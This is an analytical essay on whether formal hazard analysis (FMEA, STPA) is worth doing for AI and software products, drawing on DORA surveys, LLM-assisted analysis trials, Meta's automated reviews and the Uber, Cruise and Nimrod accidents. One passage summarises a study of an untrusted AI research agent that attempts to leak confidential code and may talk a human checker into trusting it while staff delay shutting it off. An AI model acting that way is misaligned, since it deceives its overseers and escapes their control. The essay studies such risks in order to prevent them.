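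DORA's advice leaves room for analysis. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, which still relies on the 2019 survey, recommends that a colleague review each change and that automated tests catch most errors. It also calls treating all changes equally a mistake, and advises companies to flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. It keeps a role for boards in decisions that trade speed against business risk. A team can cite DORA to argue that a new greeting doesn't need a committee's approval, but not to refuse a six-hour review when the shop doubles its refund limit.

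In 2025, DORA sorted teams into seven types. Nearly 40% of respondents belonged to the two types that do well on both speed and stability, which supports DORA's long-standing view that teams needn't choose between them. Another 17% were "constrained by process": their software was stable, but inefficient procedures used up their effort and burnout was high. These are the teams that opponents of heavy process have in mind. But 15% were "stable and methodical", releasing slowly, producing good work and reporting little burnout, so slow, careful work needn't burn people out. DORA warns that the names are its own interpretation, and the types don't show which teams did any hazard analysis.

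AI has strained the safeguards that were supposed to replace the boards. AI use was linked to slower delivery in the 2024 survey and faster delivery in the 2025 survey, but to instability in both (RedMonk, 2025). Google Cloud (2025) says a growing volume of changes leads to instability unless a team has strong automated tests and fast feedback. By 2026, testing and change approval had become the bottleneck at companies where AI speeds up coding, according to a DORA report described in @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026). In *AI is an Amplifier* (2026), Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, counts code review among the bottlenecks.

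Reviewers now have more code to read in the same number of hours, so "we have peer review" is a weaker argument against formal analysis. The extra reading also makes any added manual step harder to justify. But a hazard analysis can show reviewers which few parts of the product need their attention. At the shop, those would be the order lookup and the payment call.

### Safety work that makes nobody safer

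One objection to formal analysis comes from within safety research. Andrew Rae and David Provan, of Griffith University in Australia, argue in *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019) that organisations confuse safety work with the safety of work. Safety work is what people do in the name of safety, such as audits, forms, meetings and risk assessments, while the safety of work is whether the job itself is safe. Companies usually assume that more safety work makes the job safer, but they seldom check. They keep doing the safety work because it has other uses, such as reassuring managers and showing regulators and customers that the company takes safety seriously.

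In "Safety clutter", Rae, Provan and colleagues (2018) use the term for procedures, documents and roles that exist for safety's sake but don't make operations any safer. They describe three ways it builds up, all of which could happen at the shop. Through duplication, the team might answer "what could go wrong?" on a privacy form, an AI ethics checklist, a supplier assessment and an FMEA. Through generalisation, the chatbot's engineers might have to answer a question about forklift trucks on a company-wide form because the warehouse needs it. Through over-specification, a rule written for refunds might require three signatures for a spelling correction.

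Clutter accumulates because adding a rule after an accident is easy, and removing one means arguing that nobody needs it. Whoever removes it can expect the blame if something later goes wrong. DORA describes the same habit in software companies, which respond to failures by adding approvals. Clutter wastes time and can teach people that safety is something they do for the head office rather than part of their own job.

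A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. The safety case was arguably worse than nothing because it gave people a reason not to worry.

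Rae and Provan rely mostly on argument and examples. They don't compare accident rates at cluttered and uncluttered companies, so we can't tell from their work what share of safety work is wasted. Their complaint is about activity that has no effect on the job, so it isn't a reason to stop looking for hazards. A team can check whether its own analysis had an effect by listing the decisions that the analysis changed. If the shop does this after three months and the list includes the new rule in the payment system, the analysis was worth doing. If the list is empty, either the product was already safe or the team was just filling in forms, and the shop should find out which before doing another analysis.

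A team is right to object to a fourth form that overlaps with three others, and the best response is to merge all four. If the only form in use is a general ethics checklist that nobody reads, replacing it with a short hazard analysis might save time.

### A model with no fixed use

FMEA and STPA both start from a system's purpose, and a general-purpose model has no specific one. People in the earlier interviews raised this concern, and the image-generator trial partly confirms it. Rismani and colleagues found it hard to break the model itself into parts or draw it as a control structure, so they analysed what surrounds it instead, using each method once at each of three stages.

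| Stage | FMEA: failure modes | STPA: unsafe control actions | A finding from this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 | The staff who set the filtering rules may deliver them too late |
| Combining the model with filters in a product | 14 | 16 | The team that tunes the model doesn't see what the output filter catches |
| An artist using the product | 11 | 9 | Some artists can't make images of ideas from their own culture |
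| Total | 47 | 47 | |

The six analyses took 60 to 72 hours in all, not counting the interviews and workshops beforehand. For the last stage, the researchers had to invent an example use in which a filmmaker prepares a storyboard for a client. Even then, they covered only part of the filmmaker's work.

The researchers judged some of the findings to be new because they couldn't find them discussed in research papers or the media. Several concerned communication between teams, which companies rarely publish anything about. But being absent from published work doesn't show that the findings required a formal method. The same people might also have found the late filtering rules by brainstorming for 70 hours without one. The trial also couldn't show that any predicted failure would happen, and the researchers admit that such predictions are hard to validate. They recorded no product team changing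 anything as a result.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius tried STPA on a scenario in which an AI company lets an agent it doesn't fully trust help with research on its confidential code. The loss to prevent was a leak of that code. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for the same scenario. Mylius drew the control structure, focused on one of 18 hazards, and traced four unsafe control actions to their possible causes.

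In the most interesting scenario, staff detect an attempted leak but delay switching the agent off. The analysis suggests several possible reasons, which can occur together. Managers may want to finish important research, the security staff may have no authority to overrule them, and everyone may persuade themselves that closer monitoring will be enough. The agent may also talk a human checker into trusting it. None of these is a fault in the model, so testing only the model would miss them all. Under OpenAI's 2026 rule, staff should pause suspicious activity unless they can clear an alert within 30 minutes, which addresses this sort of delay.

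The earlier sketch hadn't spelled out these causes, but its writers never meant it to be complete, so improving on it was fairly easy. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have reached similar results. He worked from a published scenario, not a real company's arrangements. He recommends that AI companies run a pilot, and suggests that it record the hours spent and the new dangers found.

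The two trials answer about half of the objection. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, but the company that makes it has fairly fixed ways of preparing data, setting filters, releasing models and shutting them down, and it can analyse those. The objection still holds when harm depends on a use that nobody at the company has thought of. Analysts can't list such a use, and the company will learn more from a cautious, monitored release.

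### Is one method better than another?

Teams sometimes resist a particular method, usually STPA, and a few studies have compared it with other methods. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques for safety-critical software* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students applied FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis to three control systems. They found the methods about equally easy to understand and use. They identified more of the software's safety requirements with STPA, but took longer. This is modest evidence in STPA's favour, because students aren't experienced engineers and Wagner later helped to build S-Scrum around STPA.

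*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to a collision avoidance system for cars and found much the same kinds of hazard with each. FMEA found more failures of single components, and STPA found more software errors. In the image-generator trial, each method produced 47 entries.

So a team that finds STPA too strange but is willing to do an FMEA shouldn't need to argue about it for long. The shop's worst fault comes from the timing of information between two working systems, so the shop has a reason to prefer STPA. But none of these studies had a group working without a formal method, which is the first comparison a sceptical product manager would ask for.

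### Reversible, visible, widespread

A team can decide whether a change needs formal analysis by asking whether it could undo any harm the change caused, how soon it would notice the harm, and how many people the harm would reach before then.

| What could go wrong | Can the team undo it? | When would the team know? | Cases before then | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new greeting puts customers off | Yes | The same day | About 20 | Release gradually |
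| The assistant quotes the wrong delivery date | Mostly, with an apology | Within days | Dozens | Release gradually |
| The shop pays refunds twice | Only by asking for the money back | Up to a month later | About 60 | Analyse first |
| The assistant turns down valid claims in poor English | Yes, if the shop can find the customers | Perhaps never | Every such claim | Analyse first |
| The assistant reveals a customer's address | No | Only if somebody reports it | Up to 73 a year | Analyse first |

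The refused claims are the easiest to misjudge. The harm looks reversible because the shop could repay the customers, but it can't repay people it doesn't know about. A team can rely on rolling back only if the harm is both reversible and visible.

Scale can also reverse the answer. A 1% trial at the shop involves 20 chats a day. When OpenAI released its flattering model, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a 1% trial would have reached five million people. If a fault seriously hurt one user in 10,000, that trial would have hurt 500.

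Sometimes the team can change the product instead of analysing it. If the shop holds every refund for a day, its accountant can check the list each morning and reverse any double refund. The team can then go back to learning from its releases.

The test's weakness is that it only covers harms somebody has thought of, and nobody at the shop had thought of double refunds. Asking what the product can do avoids most of this problem. An assistant that can only answer questions about delivery times can do little harm that the shop can't put right. Once it can send money, look up personal records or act on another company's systems, the team should assume that some of the possible harm is irreversible, even if nobody can yet say how it would happen. The shop's team should therefore have stopped resisting formal analysis in the sprint when the assistant got the refund tool.

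## Can AI tools make the analysis fast enough?

Suppose the shop's team accepts that the refund tool needs a hazard analysis but can't find 40 hours for it. A language model can draft most of an FMEA or an STPA in minutes, because much of the work is going through a checklist. An STPA team checks each control action for four ways it could go wrong, and a model can do that for a hundred actions as easily as for one. But Leveson and Thomas report that most of the hours go into learning how the system works. Some of the remaining steps are also decisions that only certain people can make.

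| Step | What a model can draft | What it needs from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | A long list of who could be harmed and how | Which losses the managers refuse to accept |
| Control structure | A diagram based on documents and code | Whether people really work the way the documents describe |
| Unsafe control actions | Each action combined with the four types | Which of the situations occur in practice |
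| Loss scenarios | Plausible causes for each unsafe action | Facts such as the hourly copy of the payment records |
| FMEA failure modes | Dozens of ways each step can fail | Failures that staff have already seen |
| FMEA scores | A number in every box | Payment records and a list of existing checks |
| Remedies | Several options for each hazard | A manager who can make another team build one |

Better models will need less help with the facts. An AI agent that could read the shop's code would probably find the hourly copy, because its schedule has to be written down somewhere. It might also learn from old chats that customers cancel on the website and then ask the assistant to make sure. But no model can decide for the shop that £3,600 a month in double refunds is tolerable, or move the new payment rule to the top of another team's backlog.

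### A thousand hazards for two dollars

Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to draft an STPA of a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The model listed 20 people and organisations with a stake in the app, what each of them values, 145 ways they could lose it, and 1,159 hazards that could lead to those losses. Finding the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The model then merged similar hazards under human supervision, which left 50.

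One of the 50 hazards was that the app recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions, which the researchers say they wouldn't have thought of without the analysis. Another was that the app has no central dashboard for monitoring, which is more a missing remedy than a hazard. Leveson and Thomas suggest seven to ten hazards, far fewer than 50. The model's list of losses included "lack of personalization", which few teams would call unacceptable.

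The researchers developed remedies for three of the 50 hazards: poor personalisation, missing monitoring, and users being unable to withdraw consent. The model suggested 10 to 15 remedies for each. The researchers then examined one control action, in which data scientists change the model or its instructions, and found that their new dashboard would work only if someone checked it, but nobody had been assigned to do so. They added automatic alerts, a way to remove false alarms, and a person to check in with the operator every month.

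The three hazards in the example did not include the one most likely to kill a walker. The example was only meant to illustrate the method, but a busy team would also have to choose among the hazards, and the model's list wouldn't make the choice obvious. Reading all 1,159 hazards at one minute each would take more than 19 hours. Hong and colleagues warn that the analysis can quickly become unmanageable and feel like a paperwork exercise. They didn't compare the results with an expert's analysis, so it is unclear what the model missed.

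### Trials with experts

The most useful recent trial is *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026), which looked for new failure modes in software that plans radiotherapy. Experts had already analysed the software twice, listing 68 failure modes in one study and 290 in the other. Medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers then each asked one of four language models for more, using whatever instructions and documents they liked.

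The models produced 190 entries. The team rejected 44 as vague or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, and the remaining 79 were new. The experts gave three of the 79 a risk priority number above 125, the threshold from an earlier study. All three concerned responsibility for checks. In the worst, which scored 360, staff skip their own checks because they assume the software has already done them. In another, people assume that a colleague is responsible for checking. In the third, nobody has the job of checking the outlines that the software draws on the scan.

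The models were much worse at scoring. They gave the 79 entries an average risk priority number of 110, against 36 from the experts, who didn't look at the models' scores during their discussion. The models rated failures as more severe (7.3 against 4.1) and harder to detect (5.4 against 2.8). Some of the experts had helped to develop the software, so they may have scored it too leniently. But a team that trusted the models' scores would probably have had to act on far more than three entries.

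Two groups of users in South Africa agreed that the main dangers were plausible. They added that physicists at their hospitals check each plan and a cancer doctor reviews it, information the models didn't have.

Because the trial counted only new failure modes, it doesn't show how many of the known ones the models would have missed. Nor does it show that the models saved time. If six people spent five minutes discussing each of the 79 entries, they would have used about 40 person-hours to find three serious problems. (The five minutes are a guess.)

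In *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* (2026), Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues describe an assistant they built on GPT-4o to help hospital staff with FMEA. They examined its answers to seven test questions in detail. All seven contained sensible safety advice but also invented material, mostly references to sections of a guideline that didn't support the advice. Even so, 51 radiotherapy professionals from 11 countries, most with more than ten years' experience, gave the assistant a median of 4 out of 5 for effectiveness. They had volunteered for the survey and may have asked easier questions than the test questions, but a team can't use its own satisfaction to judge whether a draft is correct.

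Results in other fields are similarly mixed. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, describes case studies of electric scooters and car seats in which ChatGPT found failure modes that human analysts had missed. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites older trials with worse results. In one, 64% of a model's answers to hazard analysis questions contained something useful. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA. In a third, four models analysed industrial processes without human help, and only 19% to 37% of their scenarios made sense. Companies have released much stronger models since, so these error rates are probably out of date.

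*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) automated parts of STPA by querying models repeatedly and compared the results with reference answers. With more queries, the models' coverage rose quickly and then levelled off at about 92%, while the share of correct entries kept falling. A separate round of checking removed some of the wrong entries. The missing 8% would matter in a safety case. A model that works from a single document also can't find a fault like the double refund if the document doesn't mention the hourly copy.

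*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools for safety analysis, treating them as whole systems. The hazards it finds include an unlogged model call, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the results. A team using such a tool should at least record which model wrote each entry and who checked it.

### More code, too few reviewers

AI also speeds up the work that the analysis has to keep up with. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes each of them finished. The company reached the target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 proposed changes a month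 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of changes were labelled as written by AI.

The total number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because there were more developers, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. A reviewer who still read everything would have had about three and a half times as many lines to read, but reviewers didn't read everything.

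| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89 | 211 |
| Changes that a person commented on in writing | 39 | 65 |
| Changes that no person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The company used automated reviewers to make up for this, and they covered about 84% of changes by the end. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

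Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that such measures miss many defects. They would miss the shop's double refund, for example. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms will probably see smaller gains in output.

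In open-source AI projects, AI's effect on review is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. But for the most heavily automated accounts, which the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%.

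Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. If the number of reviewers stays the same, those who check every change could have up to 2.8 times as much work, while those who check each release would have 1.3 times as much. With a 180% increase in coding activity, each release would also contain about 2.2 times as much coding work (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

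More and bigger releases would add fairly little time to hazard analysis. The shop's team planned 13 half-hour screenings a quarter, one for each release. With 30% more releases it would do 17, and if each took an hour because the releases were bigger, the total would rise from 6.5 hours to 17, still under 1% of the team's time. Finding people is harder, because the payment engineer needed for two hours of analysis may now have twice as many changes to review.

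### Meta's automated reviews

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has automated product reviews on a much larger scale. These reviews cover privacy, safety and legal risks. They aren't FMEA or STPA, but they are under the same time pressure. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, an NPR article based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve a product update before it went out to billions of users. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what to do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People review a project if it involves new risks or the team asks for more feedback.

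Meta told NPR it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. But the documents showed it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's report in an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. In his account, people write rules in advance, for example on deleting data, and software applies them. Anything the software flags, or that the rules don't cover, goes to a person.

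The following spring, Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for products, described a bigger role for AI in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). He writes that Meta does tens of thousands of reviews a year, and that in most cases AI does a first pass and experts double-check it. AI also fills in documents and scans product proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code, which is earlier than most of the reviews that ethics staff described in the interviews. Protti wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". The post gives no figures on how often the automated reviews miss a risk.

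Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. This seems to be the most serious criticism, because an automated decision depends on the answers it is given, and an engineer can give a wrong answer in good faith.

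In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, an article for the privacy group EPIC, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that AI can only repeat patterns, so it would copy Meta's past approvals and couldn't identify new risks. The claim about new risks is too strong, since the models in the radiotherapy trial found 79 failure modes that two expert analyses had missed. Whether it would copy past approvals depends on how Meta built the system, and this is less of a concern if people write the rules. They make a stronger case that Meta's leaders remain responsible for whatever the system approves.

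In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, leaving fewer people to do the double-checking. Protti said that technology could now handle routine decisions (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). In *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, Radical Compliance put the number of job cuts at more than 100 but doubted that AI was the main cause. The quoted parts of Protti's memo mention automation, not AI, and Meta had hired heavily a few years earlier.

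Auditing a sample of automated reviews gives limited protection. As an invented example, suppose a company automates 27,000 of its 30,000 yearly reviews, and one in 200 of the automated reviews misses a serious risk that the rules don't cover. If auditors re-examine a random 5% of the automated reviews and spot every mistake, they will find about seven of the 135 missed risks. The company could then see that its system has a gap and search for similar cases, but most of the 135 products would already be in use.

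### Does automation remove the valuable part?

The main objection to AI-drafted analysis is that the purpose of an analysis is the team's discussion, not the document. If a model writes the analysis overnight, the team gets the table without the kind of discussion that made Google's road-closure developers ask for more time.

Siddique turns part of this objection into a formal model. Engineers who start from an AI draft tend to stay within its categories, spend most of their time checking its entries instead of looking for missing ones, and doubt their own findings when the AI didn't list them. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes also cut the schedule. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. In Siddique's model, these effects reduce the engineer's independent thinking so much that they catch only about 9% of what the AI missed. Together they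 find 68%, fewer than the engineer would have found alone.

If the engineer does the analysis first and then asks the AI for gaps, the model gives 90%. Siddique therefore argues that the order of work matters more than the quality of the tool. But the numbers are illustrative, not measured, and the comparison is slightly unfair. The 68% assumes that managers cut the analysis time by 40%, say from 40 hours to 24, while the 90% assumes no cut, although Siddique's definition allows for one. With the same cut, the engineer would first find only 51% (0.6 × 85%), and the AI would add about 16 points. The total would be 67%, so going first would no longer give an advantage. On these assumptions, keeping the full analysis time matters at least as much as the order.

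A good enough AI could also reverse the result. By Siddique's formula, starting from the draft does no harm if the AI alone finds at least 84% of the hazards (the paper gives 74%, apparently a slip). Nobody has measured whether current models reach that level on a real product, and doing so would be hard because nobody has a complete list of a product's hazards.

The radiotherapy trial in effect used the order that Siddique recommends. Experts did two analyses before anyone asked a model, then met to judge the models' suggestions without looking at their scores. The trial therefore supports using AI as a second analyst but provides little evidence about using it to replace the first.

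The objection also assumes that teams already discuss possible harms. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) describe a tool, built by researchers at Google, that warns people about possible harms while they write instructions for a language model. It shows news stories about related AI incidents and an editable list of possible uses, affected people and harms. Ten Google employees helped design it. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harm while writing instructions, but none of the other six did. The ten rated the AI-generated uses 4.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the AI-generated harms 3.8 and a cartoon-style assistant 2.8.

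The researchers then tested the finished tool with 42 people. After using it, participants were better at identifying harms on their own and thought more about users and less about the model. This is encouraging because the tool taught people to look for harm instead of doing it for them. But Farsight doesn't help people fix the harms they find, and recognising a harm during a study is much easier than delaying a launch because of it.

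For a team that does no analysis, as seems to be common, an AI draft is probably an improvement even if people only skim it. A team that already meets should do its own work first and use the AI draft afterwards. At the shop, an engineer from the assistant's team, the payment engineer, a support agent and someone from finance could meet for two hours to draw the control structure by hand. A model could then list unsafe control actions and possible causes, and the same four people could spend another two hours reviewing the ones that seem likely or serious. That takes 16 person-hours instead of 40, and the payment engineer is there to answer questions such as how old the order record is.

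## What happens when accidents or laws force adoption?

Google's engineers chose to learn STPA, and the shop's team can choose whether to spend 16 hours on an analysis. Other companies have had less choice because someone had died, a regulator had withdrawn a permit or a law was about to take effect. Such pressure gets companies to hire safety staff and write documents, but it less reliably gets them to look for hazards. Whether they do seems to depend largely on what investigators and regulators ask to see.

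### Uber after a fatal crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee behind the wheel, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking down at a phone.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and discarded the record of her movements with each change. Uber's engineers hadn't accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. But Uber trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators they had encountered some. If the engineers and the trainers had drawn a control structure together, they might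 have noticed that the software left out a danger the trainers knew about.

Uber had also weakened its safeguards one at a time, and had a reason for most of the changes.

| Safeguard | What Uber did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's built-in automatic braking | Switched it off in self-driving mode | The radars of the two systems could interfere |
| Emergency braking by Uber's own software | Held it back for one second, and didn't brake hard if a crash was already unavoidable | False alarms could cause violent manoeuvres |
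| A second employee in the car | Removed in autumn 2017 | A new tablet made note-taking easier, and Uber could run more cars |
| Video of the operator | Seldom watched it | Managers usually checked only after a report of a possible violation |

That left one person as the last safeguard, and the software did not warn that person when it held back the brakes. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own braking system switched on, and the car avoided the woman in 17, assuming the sensors worked perfectly.

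Uber's unit had more than 1,000 employees at the time, but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager who worked only on safety. The head of operations handled safety as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop with a top speed of 25 miles per hour instead of 45. By then it had a safety department separate from the developers, two trained employees in each car, and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. Any employee could ask for testing to stop. The software now kept its record of a person's movements and allowed for people crossing anywhere. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car braked in time, but this is a weak test because the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent.

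The unit also began to build a safety management system, a company-wide routine for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. This was the change most likely to make hazard analysis a habit, but it was also the slowest, and Uber expected to finish it by 2024.

Quartz reported that in July 2019 Uber's Advanced Technologies Group published what it called the industry's first safety case for driverless cars. In *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, a post on a mailing list for safety specialists, Martyn Thomas (2019) objected that Uber had published only the goals. He wanted to see one of the hardest goals worked out in enough detail to show what evidence would be sufficient.

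Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora and received a 26% stake (Chapman and Hull, 2020, *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*). The NTSB had recommended that the unit finish its safety management system, and closed that recommendation in April 2024. The agency's summary, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, mentions the sale but not whether anyone finished the system.

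Some of the safety work done at Uber's unit probably carried over to Aurora with the staff who moved there. Beuse, who had led the unit's safety team, went on to lead Aurora's, according to testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In spring 2025, Aurora began regular driverless truck deliveries between Dallas and Houston after closing its safety case, meaning that the company itself judged the argument complete (Aurora, 2025). Aurora might have written a safety case without Uber's staff. But it finished the argument before it removed the drivers, whereas Uber's unit had put its cars on public roads without a safety plan.

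### Cruise after its crash

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), had its worst accident on 2 October 2023 in San Francisco. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. About 0.05 seconds later it started to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The software had recorded the collision as a side impact, and Cruise's engineers had programmed the car to leave the traffic lane after a side impact. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that they may have chosen this behavior in response to months of complaints about Cruise cars blocking roads. If so, the fix for one problem created another, as with the drones that returned to a boat that had moved. An STPA team would have had to ask when pulling over is dangerous, and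 could plausibly have thought of a person trapped under the car.

Cruise's staff at first called the accident an "insane hypothetical". Koopman argues that people hit by one car do land in the next lane, and that a car whose software can't predict this should at least slow down near a likely collision. That is easier to say in hindsight, and Koopman, who originated a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, naturally favours formal safety analysis. But the pull-over fault could hurt anyone trapped under the car, not only someone first hit by another vehicle.

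Cruise and GM hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate what Cruise had told officials. The firm interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators the next day. In the briefings, Cruise played or tried to play a video and waited for questions. Bad internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging, and nobody at Cruise pointed it out. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive the regulators.

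Cruise also shared information poorly internally. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), a longer analysis of the same events, notes that the contractors who supported the cars remotely seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning.

The lawyers' mandate didn't cover the safety of Cruise's cars or its safety processes, so, as Koopman points out, they left out the company's risk analysis, test strategy and backlog of unsolved hazards. The public therefore still doesn't know whether Cruise had identified the danger of pulling over and accepted it, or had never thought of it. A company that never thought of the danger needs a better analysis, while one that accepted it needs someone with the authority to refuse the risk. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the lawyers wrote almost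 nothing about GM's role, although GM was also their client.

The regulators concentrated on disclosure as well. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, accusing it of not disclosing the dragging. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 because two crash reports had left it out. NHTSA's *Consent Order* also required Cruise to report every 90 days for two years on its operations, software updates, traffic violations and safety measurements. That comes to about 32 reports. Cruise had to describe how it assessed its own safety and which thresholds it used, but the order doesn't mention hazard analysis, and a company could send in 32 good reports without looking for a single new danger. (NHTSA kept a separate investigation of the driving software open.)

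Cruise had little time to comply with the order. Seventy-five days after NHTSA signed it, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business. By then, only the first report on operations and a plan for better crash reporting had come due. GM said robotaxis would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market (Fortune, 2024).

Both companies mostly fixed what investigators had asked about. The NTSB asked how Uber managed risk, and Uber built a safety department. Cruise's regulators asked why they hadn't heard about the dragging, and Cruise promised better reports. Cruise went somewhat further by recalling and changing the software and announcing a new post of chief safety officer.

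### The hazard that was in the file

A company can also produce the document a rule requires and learn nothing from it. The classic example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that burned in 2006 despite its safety case.

The Ministry of Defence had begun requiring safety cases for its aircraft, including old ones like the Nimrod, which had been in service since 1969. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. A project team at the ministry managed the contract, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

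Haddon-Cave's 2009 review concluded that fuel had probably overflowed from a tank during mid-air refuelling, run into a bay on the plane's right side and touched a very hot air pipe. The pipe was part of the original design, engineers had extended the hot-air system around the end of the 1970s, and the air force had added mid-air refuelling in the 1980s. Each change had its own purpose, and nobody had properly examined their combined effect.

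The safety case was supposed to be that examination. Its writers listed the danger of a fire from this pipe but left the entry "open" and "unclassified", meaning that nobody had dealt with it or worked out how serious it was. When BAE presented its work in 2004, about 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% unclassified. The review found that BAE let its customer believe the job was finished. QinetiQ supported the work without reading the reports properly. The ministry's team then rated the leftover hazards itself, on a basis the review considered hopelessly inadequate, and judged the fire risk tolerable two years before the plane caught fire.

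The review criticises individuals and also describes the conditions they worked in. Budget cuts and reorganisation at the ministry since 1998 had taken people's attention away from airworthiness. The project team gave the safety case to a fairly junior member with little supervision, and involved too few of the people who flew and maintained the plane. BAE's staff rushed the work and cut corners. Almost everyone assumed the plane was safe, so they were writing up a conclusion they already held. Nobody went back to the open entry, even when a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod in November 2004.

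Having three organisations involved probably made matters worse, because each could assume another had checked. Haddon-Cave recommended that future safety cases be short, easy to understand and home-grown, so that the people who run the equipment do the thinking.

### What Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act comes close to making hazard analysis compulsory. It requires a risk management system for "high-risk" AI, which the law defines mainly by use. The category covers listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and policing, and AI used as a safety component in products that already need an outside safety check, such as medical devices and lifts. Cars come under separate vehicle rules, so Article 9 would not have applied directly to Uber's or Cruise's cars.

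It doesn't apply to the shop's refund assistant either. The assistant can pay out money, but customer service isn't on the list, so the shop's main duty under the Act is to tell customers they are talking to a machine. If the shop builds a tool to rank applicants for temporary Christmas jobs in Ireland, it has to follow the steps in Article 9, because hiring is on the list.

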